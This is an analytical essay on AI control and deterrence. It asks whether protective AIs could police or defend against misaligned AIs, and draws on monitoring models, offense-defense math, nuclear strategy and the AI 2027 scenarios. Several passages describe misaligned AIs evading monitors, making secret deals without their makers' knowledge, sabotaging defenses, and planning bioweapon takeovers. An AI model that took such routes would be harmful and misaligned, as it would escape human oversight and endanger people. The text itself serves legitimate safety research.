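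Monitors can keep misaligned AIs from spreading by catching them and taking some of their resources. The expected sanction is the chance that monitors catch a misaligned AI, multiplied by the fraction of its resources they then take. This has to be at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to people. The tax on savers that Christiano suggests would have to meet the same condition.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population, and Mohseni assumes that misaligned ones catch nobody. If half the AIs are misaligned, the chance of detection is half what it would be if all of them were aligned. Misaligned AIs then die out only if

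aligned share of AIs > share left to people / expected sanction when every monitor is aligned.

| Share left to people | Expected sanction when every monitor is aligned | Aligned share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | more than 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | more than 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | no share is enough |
| 0.9 | 1 | more than 90% |

In the first row, monitors might catch every misaligned AI and take half of what it has. If only 20% of AIs are aligned, they catch a fifth as many, and the expected sanction falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is exactly what misaligned AIs gain by giving nothing. At 25% aligned, the misaligned share shrinks and eventually disappears. At 15%, it grows, which leaves fewer honest monitors and makes it grow faster. A fairly small change in the starting share can therefore decide whether misaligned AIs disappear or spread.

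The proportional standard applies again in the last row, but for a different reason. Even if aligned monitors caught every offender and took everything it had, people who wanted to keep nine-tenths of the resources would need more than nine-tenths of the AIs to be aligned. When people want to keep less, policing can work with a much smaller aligned share, as the first row shows.

Monitors from outside the AI population would remove the threshold, and Mohseni recommends using them. Their chance of catching an offender doesn't fall when misaligned AIs spread. In the first two rows, misaligned AIs would then die out from any starting point, even if nearly all AIs were misaligned at first. Protective AIs could play this role if people built and checked them separately, instead of choosing monitors from whatever AIs were already in use. (This is an inference. Mohseni doesn't say who the outside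 monitors should be.)

A small protective force might then be as effective as a large aligned majority, but only if it could enforce its sanctions. In the model, monitors can remove resources from any AI they catch, however large it is. Monitors with 1% of the world's compute couldn't take resources by force from an AI with 10%, so they would have to rely on whoever owns the hardware or controls the power supply. They would also have to be skilled enough to detect an AI that was trying to hide.

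### If only a tenth of the AIs are aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with many superintelligent AIs, a tenth of them aligned, to one with a single superintelligence, but a tenth falls well short of most of these requirements. They assume that each new AI has an independent one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, chance variations tend to even out, so about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned.

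Having a large number of AIs helps only if an aligned share of one tenth is enough. The table shows the chance that the aligned share exceeds each of two possible thresholds, using the paper's one-in-ten figure.

| Number of AIs | More than 5% are aligned | More than 20% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 94% | less than 0.1% |

The argument for having many AIs rather than one depends on how large the "critical mass" of aligned AIs has to be. If people are safe whenever more than 5% of AIs are aligned, having many is far better. If more than 20% must be aligned, as in Mohseni's first case, having many makes failure nearly certain, and a single AI is the better gamble.

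The AIs' chances of being aligned are also unlikely to be independent. A few companies develop the leading AIs by similar methods, and each company runs many copies of the same model. A one-in-ten chance of alignment might therefore mean a one-in-ten chance that nearly all the AIs are aligned, in which case having more AIs would add little safety.

The other nine-tenths might also combine against the aligned tenth, depending on how many different goals they have. Suppose two misaligned groups with incompatible goals each hold 45% of the resources, and the aligned AIs hold 10%. Suppose also that the larger side wins everything and its members divide it in proportion to their original resources. If the two misaligned groups join forces, each gets half. If one of them joins with the aligned AIs instead, that group gets about 82% and the aligned AIs get 18%. Each misaligned group would therefore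 rather join with the aligned AIs, who end up with more than their original 10%. This is a simple version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison with small states in coalitions.

By the same arithmetic, people lose if one misaligned group holds 60%, because that group needs no partner. The arithmetic also assumes that partners keep their promises. Once the second misaligned group is gone, the first could turn on its smaller ally, the aligned AIs, who would then have no one left to join. The aligned AIs might do better to keep both misaligned groups in existence, or to insist before the fight on an arrangement that their partner couldn't later undo.

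### How unequal AIs might settle

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, describes an arrangement of that kind. In the ending where developers slow down, the United States has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4, while China's DeepCent-2 is secretly misaligned. Some months earlier, the leading American company had about five times as much compute as its Chinese rival.

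In July 2028, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without telling its makers. It cares very little about Earth or the Chinese public and wants resources in space. The two AIs divide space according to strength, and Safer-4 gets most of it because it and the United States are more powerful. DeepCent-2 is also willing to help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. The scenario's main text doesn't give the exact split, but Safer-4 would get about 83% if only the earlier compute advantage counted.

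Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce the treaty. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once most of the chips on each side are running it, neither country could attack the other without first winning a civil war at home. The treaty's terms reflect the two sides' relative strength, but the treaty holds because its enforcer runs on most of the world's compute, a form of superiority that neither side has alone.

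A story can't show that such a deal is likely. Safer-4 also doesn't meet this report's definition of a protective AI, because it serves Americans and their allies rather than humanity as a whole. *AI 2027* warns that this ending is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* team now recommends an international deal for a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

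A follow-up scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), ends with a less favorable bargain. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, cooperate only because neither can take power alone. They gain control of weapons in several countries and prepare biological weapons, but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. Even so, Elara-3, an aligned AI on the stronger side, agrees to give Deep-2 half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, which leaves a quarter for the United States and its allies.

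In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Elara-3, the stronger side, accepts only a quarter of space because it badly wants to avoid war casualties and prefers a small share to the risk of losing everything. If people valued every part of space equally, a quarter would be better than a 90% chance of winning only if the war destroyed more than 72% of what the winner stood to gain. Elara-3's choice makes more sense if people care much more about the first quarter than about the rest. But an AI that represents people with such preferences is easy to exploit. The weaker AIs have something like a minimal deterrent, and it works well because their opponent has more to lose. Protective AIs with most of the world's resources could end up in Elara-3's position unless they could also keep an attack from killing large numbers of people.

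## Can protective AIs hold out against a more capable attacker?

Keeping an attack from killing people requires denial, which is hardest when the attacker is better than the defenders at almost everything. Protective AIs could easily be outmatched in this way, because a developer that takes the time to make its AI loyal may fall behind one that doesn't. They would then need more resources or an easier task to make up for their lower skill.

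### The second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the easier task may be enough. He is responding to the darker of AI 2027's two endings, in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

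Buterin objects that in this scenario the leading AI gains nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are today, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put some sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

Buterin gives rough figures for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But if the attacker designed a germ that the tests missed, the combined factor would fall to six, each patient would infect 2.5 people,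 and the disease would keep spreading. Buterin expects constant genetic sequencing of the environment to catch unknown germs, though a more capable attacker would presumably try out its design against the sequencing first.

He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all these measures, but argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not start one if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. Suppose Consensus-1 values its present position at 80, total control at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It would gain 20 by winning and lose 80 by failing, so its attack threshold is an 80% chance of success. Defenses with slightly more than a 20% chance of holding would deter it. If it expected people to discover its aims and shut it down, its present position might be worth only 30, and the defenses would need slightly more than a 70% chance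 of holding.

Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. The leading AI must also be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To meet the third condition, he proposes giving people their own loyal AIs to check what a more persuasive AI tells them, starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

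### How far behind is too far?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who was *AI 2027*'s lead author, agrees that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But in the ending that Buterin criticizes, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal, and Kokotajlo imagines the leading AIs and their companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so the sensors and filters would have to come from the AIs planning the attack. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that those AIs could fail to produce any device that got in their way, or produce a poor version of it.

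The researcher Tom Davidson thought people might notice if an AI neglected important defensive projects. A company's staff could ask its AI and, separately, human experts to list the 50 most promising ones. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what the omission meant, since an AI can fund plenty of worthy projects and neglect only those that threaten its plans.

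He himself thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not need to be. That is close to requiring superiority in skill. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could devise an attack the friendly one hadn't thought of or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects alignment work to set a company back by more than that.

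Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems fine, since large physical projects take years. He and Kokotajlo could both be right about different attacks. If the leading AI needs two years to build the factories and weapons for an attack, a defender six months behind still has 18 months to prepare. But if the leading AI can attack within a month using existing laboratories and other people's computers, the defender is five months too late. The attacker chooses which kind of attack to make, which favors Kokotajlo's view. But air filters don't require a superintelligence, and people could install them before either AI exists.

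Kokotajlo accepts that defenses could prevent a single decapitating strike, but he argues that the defender could still lose a longer war. France, for example, could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies together. The attacker in this example has both more resources and more skill, so it doesn't show whether an advantage in one can make up for a disadvantage in the other. And if a long war would leave the aggressor worse off, the defender's ability to survive the first strike might be enough to deter it.

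### Would people let protective AIs fight?

Even a loyal and capable AI could lose because people held it back. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AIs, and responsible owners may be reluctant to use them aggressively. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

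He saw only extreme options as workable. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building such AIs, set up a massive defense system after a disaster, or rely on friendly AIs that they could no longer correct. He thought people were unlikely to carry out any of these options.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains how the law limits defensive AIs. The humans who control a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so it can't enter someone else's servers just because a hostile AI is running there. If the owner of the servers refuses permission, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only once the hostile AI had broken the law. No one could lawfully stop an AI that took over without doing anything illegal.

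Obeying the law also has advantages for the defender. A lawful AI can have public credibility, staff, money and the cooperation of the authorities, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that governments could give it the legal status of a police force, an army or a security service. The more power it gets this way, the more its loyalty matters. The legal limits on a defender look easier to fix than a gap in skill, since a legislature could authorize certain emergency actions in advance. Distrust is harder to fix, because nobody yet has a good way to show that a protective AI deserves trust.

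### When both sides search harder

Whether attack is easier than defense can depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled this for software flaws. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number is

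A × (N − D)/N.

Once either side has found all N flaws, it can't find any more by putting in more effort. The table shows the results for a system with ten flaws. Unlike the original model, the last column assumes that two of the ten flaws are too subtle for the defender ever to find.

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes equal effort | If the attacker makes twice the effort | If efforts are equal but two flaws are beyond the defender |
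|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer it can use. When the defender has found them all, the attacker has none to use, even if it searches twice as hard. A weaker defender can therefore shut out a stronger attacker if the attacker's only advantage is that it searches more.

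In the last column, the attacker is more skilled than the defender. The results match those for equal skill until the defender has found every flaw it can recognize. After that, extra effort helps only the attacker. The defender would have no warning, because its search would seem to have succeeded.

Software rarely reaches the bottom row. If a system has 10,000 flaws and the defender finds 99% of them, an attacker that can find a tenth of all the flaws will still have about ten to use. The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers add whenever they change the code. But it also leaves out the possibility, noted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

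They find a similar pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can break through a thin defensive line by massing its troops at one point, but if both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually have enough troops to hold the whole front. This happens only if a fully defended point can stop an attack and the defender can defend every point.

Missile defense probably fails the second test. If one interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, then ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let two through on average, and a thousand fired at a thousand let 200 through. So when both sides spend more, more missiles hit. To close every path, a defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones that can hover and coordinate might do better.

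Defense may be even harder in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped develop. If so, protective AIs could be more capable than the attacker and still fail to stop an attack. The forum post on the offense-defense balance rates biology as strongly favoring attackers at present and computer networks as moderately favoring them, though it calls its ratings speculative. Buterin's filters, which are an attempt to cover every point of attack, don't depend on finding a cure, because a filter works against an airborne germ that nobody has identified.

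### Adding layers

Defenders can also use several layers of protection, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) calculated how many layers would stop large numbers of AI agents that each try something different. If an attack gets past each layer with probability p, it gets past n layers with probability pⁿ, so each added layer multiplies its chance of success by p.

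His formula gives the following requirements for keeping the chance of any breach to one in a thousand. He used the 43% failure rate himself, and the 80% rate represents a more skilled attacker.

| | Each layer fails 43% of the time | Each layer fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks | about 10 layers | about 38 layers |
| Five million attacks | about 26 layers | about 100 layers |

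At the lower failure rate, a defender needs only about 16 more layers to withstand a million times as many attacks. If the failure rate rises from 43% to 80%, the defender needs 28 more, even against five attacks. Adding layers therefore works very well against an attacker with more copies but less well against one with more skill. The layers also have to fail independently, for the same reason that hidden copies of a protective AI shouldn't all share one design.

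In a second kind of defense, defenders assume that every layer will eventually fail and try to catch the intruder first. Here the relative speed of the two sides matters most. In Lohn's model, if a defender detects intruders at the same rate as they break through layers, an attack has about a one-in-485-million chance of passing 20 layers undetected. If the attacker doubles its speed and the defender doesn't, the chance rises to one in 22,000. Waiting for human approval could reduce protective AIs' speed by far more than half. But defenders can slow the attacker, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a network, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

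Lohn also considered attackers that learn from each failed attempt. In one example, an attacker needs about 20 attempts to break each of 15 layers and has a 5% chance of being detected on each attempt. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that any of them gets through all 15 layers is below 5%. This result depends heavily on the detection rate. If stealthier attackers cut it to 1%, a single attacker would have about a 6% chance of getting through, and with 100,000 attackers a breach would be practically certain.

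### How much is an extra rook worth?

Chess offers evidence on how well extra resources can make up for less skill, because strong players can give weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. An early experiment, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, was encouraging for the weaker side. The blogger titotal, a casual player rated about 1100, had an estimated 1-in-1.3-million chance of beating the engine Stockfish in an even game. With an extra rook, titotal got a draw after about 20 games and a win after another 30 or so.

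But Stockfish's makers hadn't trained it to play from a losing position against a weak opponent. Programmers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to do that, and people find it much harder to beat.

In November 2025, a group of mostly young players in Jerusalem played chess against the engine Leela Chess Zero, each starting with an extra rook. Their average rating was 2166, a little below master level. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at the pace of blitz (games lasting a few minutes) and played up to twelve of them at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Every human winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots that play with these handicaps, estimates that a player needs a rating of about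 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

Human players do much worse when they have less time. In blitz games, where grandmasters from the world's top 50 had an extra rook but only about three minutes each, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. It played nearly 600 rating points stronger than in the slow games. By the usual rating formula, someone who could break even against it in a slow game would score only about 3% in blitz. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost blitz matches to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

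In the newest contest, Leela gave up its queen for only a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, with a score of 20 to 14. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponents couldn't use their extra material without giving some of it back.

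These scores understate how well the humans did at denial, since a defender only has to avoid losing. The Jerusalem players avoided defeat in 13 of their 31 games with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that a grandmaster named Liang, playing faster games with an extra knight, won one of 14 and drew seven. Kaufman says players in the latest contest found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would generally allow a repetition when it was still far behind. An aggressor AI with everything at stake might not accept a draw so readily.

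The imbalances are also small compared with those in the debate about AI. By traditional piece values, a player with an extra rook has about 15% more material, and one with a queen against a knight has about 20% more. Nobody has shown that skill can overcome a ninety-nine-to-one disadvantage, and even Leela would lose with only a king and three pawns. Protective AIs would also be much closer in skill to an aggressor than a casual player is to Stockfish.

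Chess leaves out several things that would help a more skilled attacker. Both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece or persuade the other's pieces to change sides. The weaker player can lose dozens of games before winning one, whereas people might not get another chance after losing to an AI. But chess also leaves out some of the defender's best options. A player can't turn extra material into more skill, as AI developers can by using more compute, and can't unplug the opponent. The results are better evidence about time than about resources, because even top players with an extra rook do badly when they have to move quickly.

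### Is equal access to AI enough for defenders?

Computer security is the area where attackers and defenders can most easily use the same AI. Buterin thinks it will eventually favor defense strongly, because developers will search their code with superhuman tools before releasing it, and attackers with the same tools will find nothing left. He does expect some flaws to remain where developers misunderstand what people want, and in unimportant programs whose makers prefer new features to better security. He concedes that if only the attacker has such a tool, the attacker will find many flaws at first.

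This works for new programs from careful developers, but much of the world runs other software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations that lag behind in technology. Security spending by companies such as Apple and Google partly protects their customers, but those customers often have homemade software and unusual systems that they must protect themselves. There are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so an AI that did the attackers' routine work could cause many more attacks without discovering any new flaws.

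Defenders have to repair the flaws they find, which can require testing, money and a halt in service. In the ten-flaw example, suppose the defender can repair only 60% of what it finds. Once both sides have found all ten flaws, the attacker can still use four, more than at any point in the original equal-effort case. Extra searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until each side has found more than eight of the ten. Better search tools for everyone could therefore leave an organization that is slow to make repairs worse off for a long time.

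Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a different example in the discussion of Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One example doesn't settle much, but it fits the difficulty with software, where people can have the means to build a defense and still not build it in time.

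Equal access to AI is therefore probably not enough for defenders who can't act on its findings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), also by Lohn, argues that asking which side the balance favors isn't very useful, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is sensible for policy, but anyone deciding how much compute to give protective AIs still needs a rough answer. Replacing a water company's old control software might reduce the amount of compute those AIs need.

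Protective AIs could close much of the gap if people allowed them to repair other people's systems. Without that permission, an aggressor could avoid the protective AIs' well-defended data centers and take over the computers of thousands of slower organizations, gaining compute from each one.

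## Which posture stays safe as AI systems keep growing?

An aggressor grows whether it takes over other people's computers or only trades and builds, so a protective force that can deter it one year may not be able to the next.

### When the target outgrows the threat

Suppose a hidden force can destroy 20 units of an aggressor's output. If the aggressor produces 100 units, it could lose 20% of its output. If it grows to produce 1,000, the same force can destroy only 2%. In Mohseni's model, a threat keeps its value only if it grows as fast as the AI's capability.

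Growth may also help the aggressor find the retaliatory force. Suppose the aggressor's chance of preventing all retaliation rises from 50% to 90% while its output grows tenfold. Its expected loss then falls from 10% of its output to 0.2%. To bring the expected loss back to 10%, the protective AIs would have to threaten all of the aggressor's output.

The threat of retaliation does not always have to grow as fast as AI systems do, because the share of resources that people need may shrink as those systems grow. In Mohseni's model, an AI no longer gains from attacking when it expects to lose a larger share than people need. The table assumes that retaliation is certain.

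| Aggressor's output | Share people need | Damage needed | Is a force that can destroy 20 units enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | more than 10 | yes |
| 1,000 | 1% | more than 10 | yes |
| 1,000 | 5% | more than 50 | no |
| 10,000 | 5% | more than 500 | no |

In the second row, technology has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so a fixed force still works. The last two rows assume that the share stops falling at 5%, after which the force has to grow at the same rate as the aggressor. Mohseni expects some such limit because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far.

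Such a force could still be minimal in the sense of staying small compared with the aggressor. But it would need a steady supply of new chips and better models, which it could not get while hiding on scattered machines with a finished model. Minimal deterrence would then lose much of the advantage of needing few resources.

Nuclear deterrence has mostly escaped this problem, which is why a country as poor as North Korea can still deter a rich one. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that even massive economic growth from advanced AI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. A government cares just as much about losing a city after its economy has grown, but an AI that measures everything in output might well care less about losing a data center as its total output grows.

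Protective AIs could therefore look for threats that grow with their target. Cutting off electricity or chips is one, since an aggressor that uses ten times as much loses ten times as much. Mohseni's results suggest two limits on it. The AI must have no other supplier, because competing suppliers undercut one another, and a single company that kept selling could defeat the threat. The threat also ends when the AI can supply itself, so Mohseni recommends tracking how far AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. (The application to protective AIs is an inference.)

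Physical targets may also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls AI capability "a moving target" for deterrence. Better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across many locations could eventually let developers advance without big data centers. The paper is discussing states that threaten to sabotage one another's projects, but a protective force that relied on destroying big data centers would have the same problem.

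### Why a weakening side may strike early

A side that expects its threat to lose value has a reason to use it now. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, explain some wars this way. A rising power can't commit itself to today's terms, because once it is stronger it will be able to demand better ones. The declining power knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance.

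Goldstein applies their argument to AIs and humanity. In an example with invented numbers, this year's resources are worth 100, and those of all later years together are worth 900. War destroys a fifth of whatever is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. People have a 60% chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 60% of the remaining 800 to them, or 480.

If people wait, the AI's chance of winning rises to 80%. It could then expect 576 from a war and would accept no less, leaving people at most 324. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's resources, they would have only 424, so they fight. A promise of more in later years would not help, since the AI would have no reason to keep it.

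A smaller shift changes the result. If people's chance of winning fell only to 55%, they could still expect 396 from fighting later. Getting all of this year's resources as well would bring their total to 496, so they would have no reason to fight now. Goldstein cites a later result by Fearon that fits this, which is that rational parties may be able to handle gradual shifts in power by bargaining. The danger comes from sudden shifts, which Goldstein fears AI will produce because models can gain abilities abruptly in training and may speed up their own improvement. A fast shift also gives the weaker side less time to find allies or build strength.

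Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off switch. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement makes the AI a little stronger in the next negotiation, while accepting an off switch makes it weaker in every later one.

In Mohseni's two-period model, humans are the declining side, but they have a milder option than war. After the first period, they can halt the development of a stronger and more independent AI and keep their current terms. Suppose resources in human hands are three times as productive as before AI, and people hold half of them. Mohseni's formula gives them a payoff of 0.78, compared with 0.63 before AI. Further development would raise productivity to ten times the pre-AI level. But people would halt it, because an AI that no longer depended on them might leave them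 only 3.8% of the resources, for a payoff of 0.32.

Both sides lose by this. A guaranteed fifth of the resources would have given people 0.86. If the AI's own productivity also rose tenfold, the other four-fifths would have given it sixteen times its present output. Mohseni shows that if the AI could commit in the first period to giving people a share later, people would halt only when no better deal existed. But the commitment has to bind an AI that may be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms depend on each side's bargaining power when it is made. Mohseni therefore recommends setting it up while people can still halt.

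Protective AIs might enforce such a bargain, but they would do it poorly with a fixed force. That force can threaten 20% of the aggressor's output this year but only 2% later, so the protective AIs have a motive to strike before the threat shrinks. The aggressor can foresee this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a similar trap between people and AI, in which both might have an incentive to strike first even though both would rather cooperate.

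### The road to superiority

Protective AIs could escape this position by outgrowing everyone else, but then their rivals would be the declining side. Consider an AI that trades peacefully and has goals of its own. If it expects the protective AIs to be able to disarm it next year, it faces the same arithmetic as the people in the earlier example. It may attack even if the protective AIs mean it no harm, because it can't be sure of that or of what their owners will want later. (This is an inference. Goldstein considers people as the declining side.)

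Governments could react the same way. In another chapter of the collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after prolonged work on strategy, diplomacy and military contacts, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

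The dangerous period could be long, because a small lead may not let the leader dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals one level behind. The leader would have to pull far ahead while others tried to steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Delaney expects that if AI takes months to years to become superintelligent, China will probably have time to notice and respond, though a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise it.

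*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some reasons why states might hold back. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. Neither reason would do much to restrain a rival AI, which would know what a more capable AI could do and might have no country to lose.

Superiority is more stable once it exists. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leader. If protective AIs were far ahead from the start and stayed ahead, nobody would feel pressure to attack before losing the chance. But they would have to be loyal and the first very capable AIs, which is a lot to ask of competing developers.

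### First-strike stability

Fear of what a rival will do can lead to preventive war when power is shifting over years, but it can also lead to violence in a single night. Schelling described a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is, so each has a reason to shoot first.

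Schelling's remedy, which Burke also saw in submarines, was weapons that can survive an attack, so their owner can wait. Schelling wanted both sides to have them because each is safer if the other can wait too, so he thought Soviet missiles that were hard to destroy could make the United States safer.

Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, defines first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody will launch a large nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next hundred years. It depends on how often crises happen and how likely a crisis is to lead someone to strike. In a crisis, one of the main things leaders weigh is the "cost of going second", or how much worse off they would be if the enemy struck first.

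The two invented forces from the discussion of nuclear strategy show how much this disadvantage can vary. The percentages are the same as before, except that every weapon survives if its owner strikes first.

| | 1,000 exposed weapons | 100 hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered if the owner strikes first | 720 | 64 |
| Delivered if the owner strikes second | 36 | about 58 |
| Cost of going second | 684 | about 6 |

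The owner of the exposed force loses 95% of its striking power by waiting, while the owner of the hidden force loses 10%, so a false alarm is far more dangerous when the force is exposed. The opponent also has to fear 720 weapons from a nervous owner if the force is exposed, compared with 64 from a patient owner if it is hidden.

Davis warns against relying too much on calculations like this. He thinks a first strike is most likely to come from desperation and fatalism, as when a leader decides that war is coming anyway. AIs might be less prone to panic, but they could cause the kind of "flash war" Brundage describes, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other's moves so fast that they do great harm before anyone can step in. A survivable force gives its owner time to wait, but an automated system might still respond immediately.

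What a force aims at matters too. Davis argues that plans to destroy the enemy's leaders, command systems and nuclear weapons add to instability, because those targets are easiest to hit in a first strike. Protective AIs would have the same problem if their plan was to disable an aggressor before it could copy itself. Even a well-hidden force would then have to hurry. A plan to cut off its power or chip supply is less urgent, since the power stations and factories will still be there next week. (The application to AIs is an inference.)

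Growth can undo this stability. If an aggressor's next model can find copies that were safe from the last one, the disadvantage of going second grows again, and so does the temptation to act early. A retaliatory force may therefore need to keep improving its hiding places more urgently than it needs to add firepower.

### Who could correct the protector?

Protective AIs with most of the world's compute might stop almost any aggressor, but nobody could stop them if they were misaligned or if someone gained control of them for private ends. Fearon similarly argues that states racing to build an all-powerful AI could have no system of accountability secure enough to trust even their own leaders with it. He cites a study of AI-enabled coups, which describes how a head of state or the leader of an AI project could build AIs with hard-to-detect loyalties to one person.

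Law doesn't remove the problem. Mohseni considers laws that still protect people after they have lost all leverage over AI. Either another AI must enforce such laws, in which case its care for people matters, or a constraint inside the AI must enforce them, and that constraint is itself a form of alignment.

Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose an aggressor has a 4% chance of defeating a small protective force and a 1% chance of defeating a dominant one. Suppose also that a disloyal protector always manages to take over if it is dominant, but succeeds only 10% of the time if it is small.

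| Chance that the protector is disloyal | Total risk with a small protector | Total risk with a dominant protector |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 4.2% | about 3% |
| 5% | about 4.5% | about 6% |

Superiority is the better choice in the first row and the worse one in the second. It is safer overall only if it reduces the risk of attack by more than it increases the risk from the protector itself. Nobody can yet measure an AI's loyalty well enough to tell a 2% chance of disloyalty from a 5% chance.

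Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that misalignment or misuse could appear long after the first very capable AI, as models and the people in charge change. If a dominant protector had a 1% chance each year of becoming disloyal, it would have about a 40% chance over fifty years. A small protector could be just as likely to become disloyal, but others might still be able to replace it.

Competing with powerful adversaries might make protective AIs less loyal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an AI that must defeat a powerful adversary has strong incentives to seek power, and that its designers have strong incentives to make it do so. If that tendency carried over to its dealings with people, the AI would be more likely to disempower them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful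 misaligned ones.

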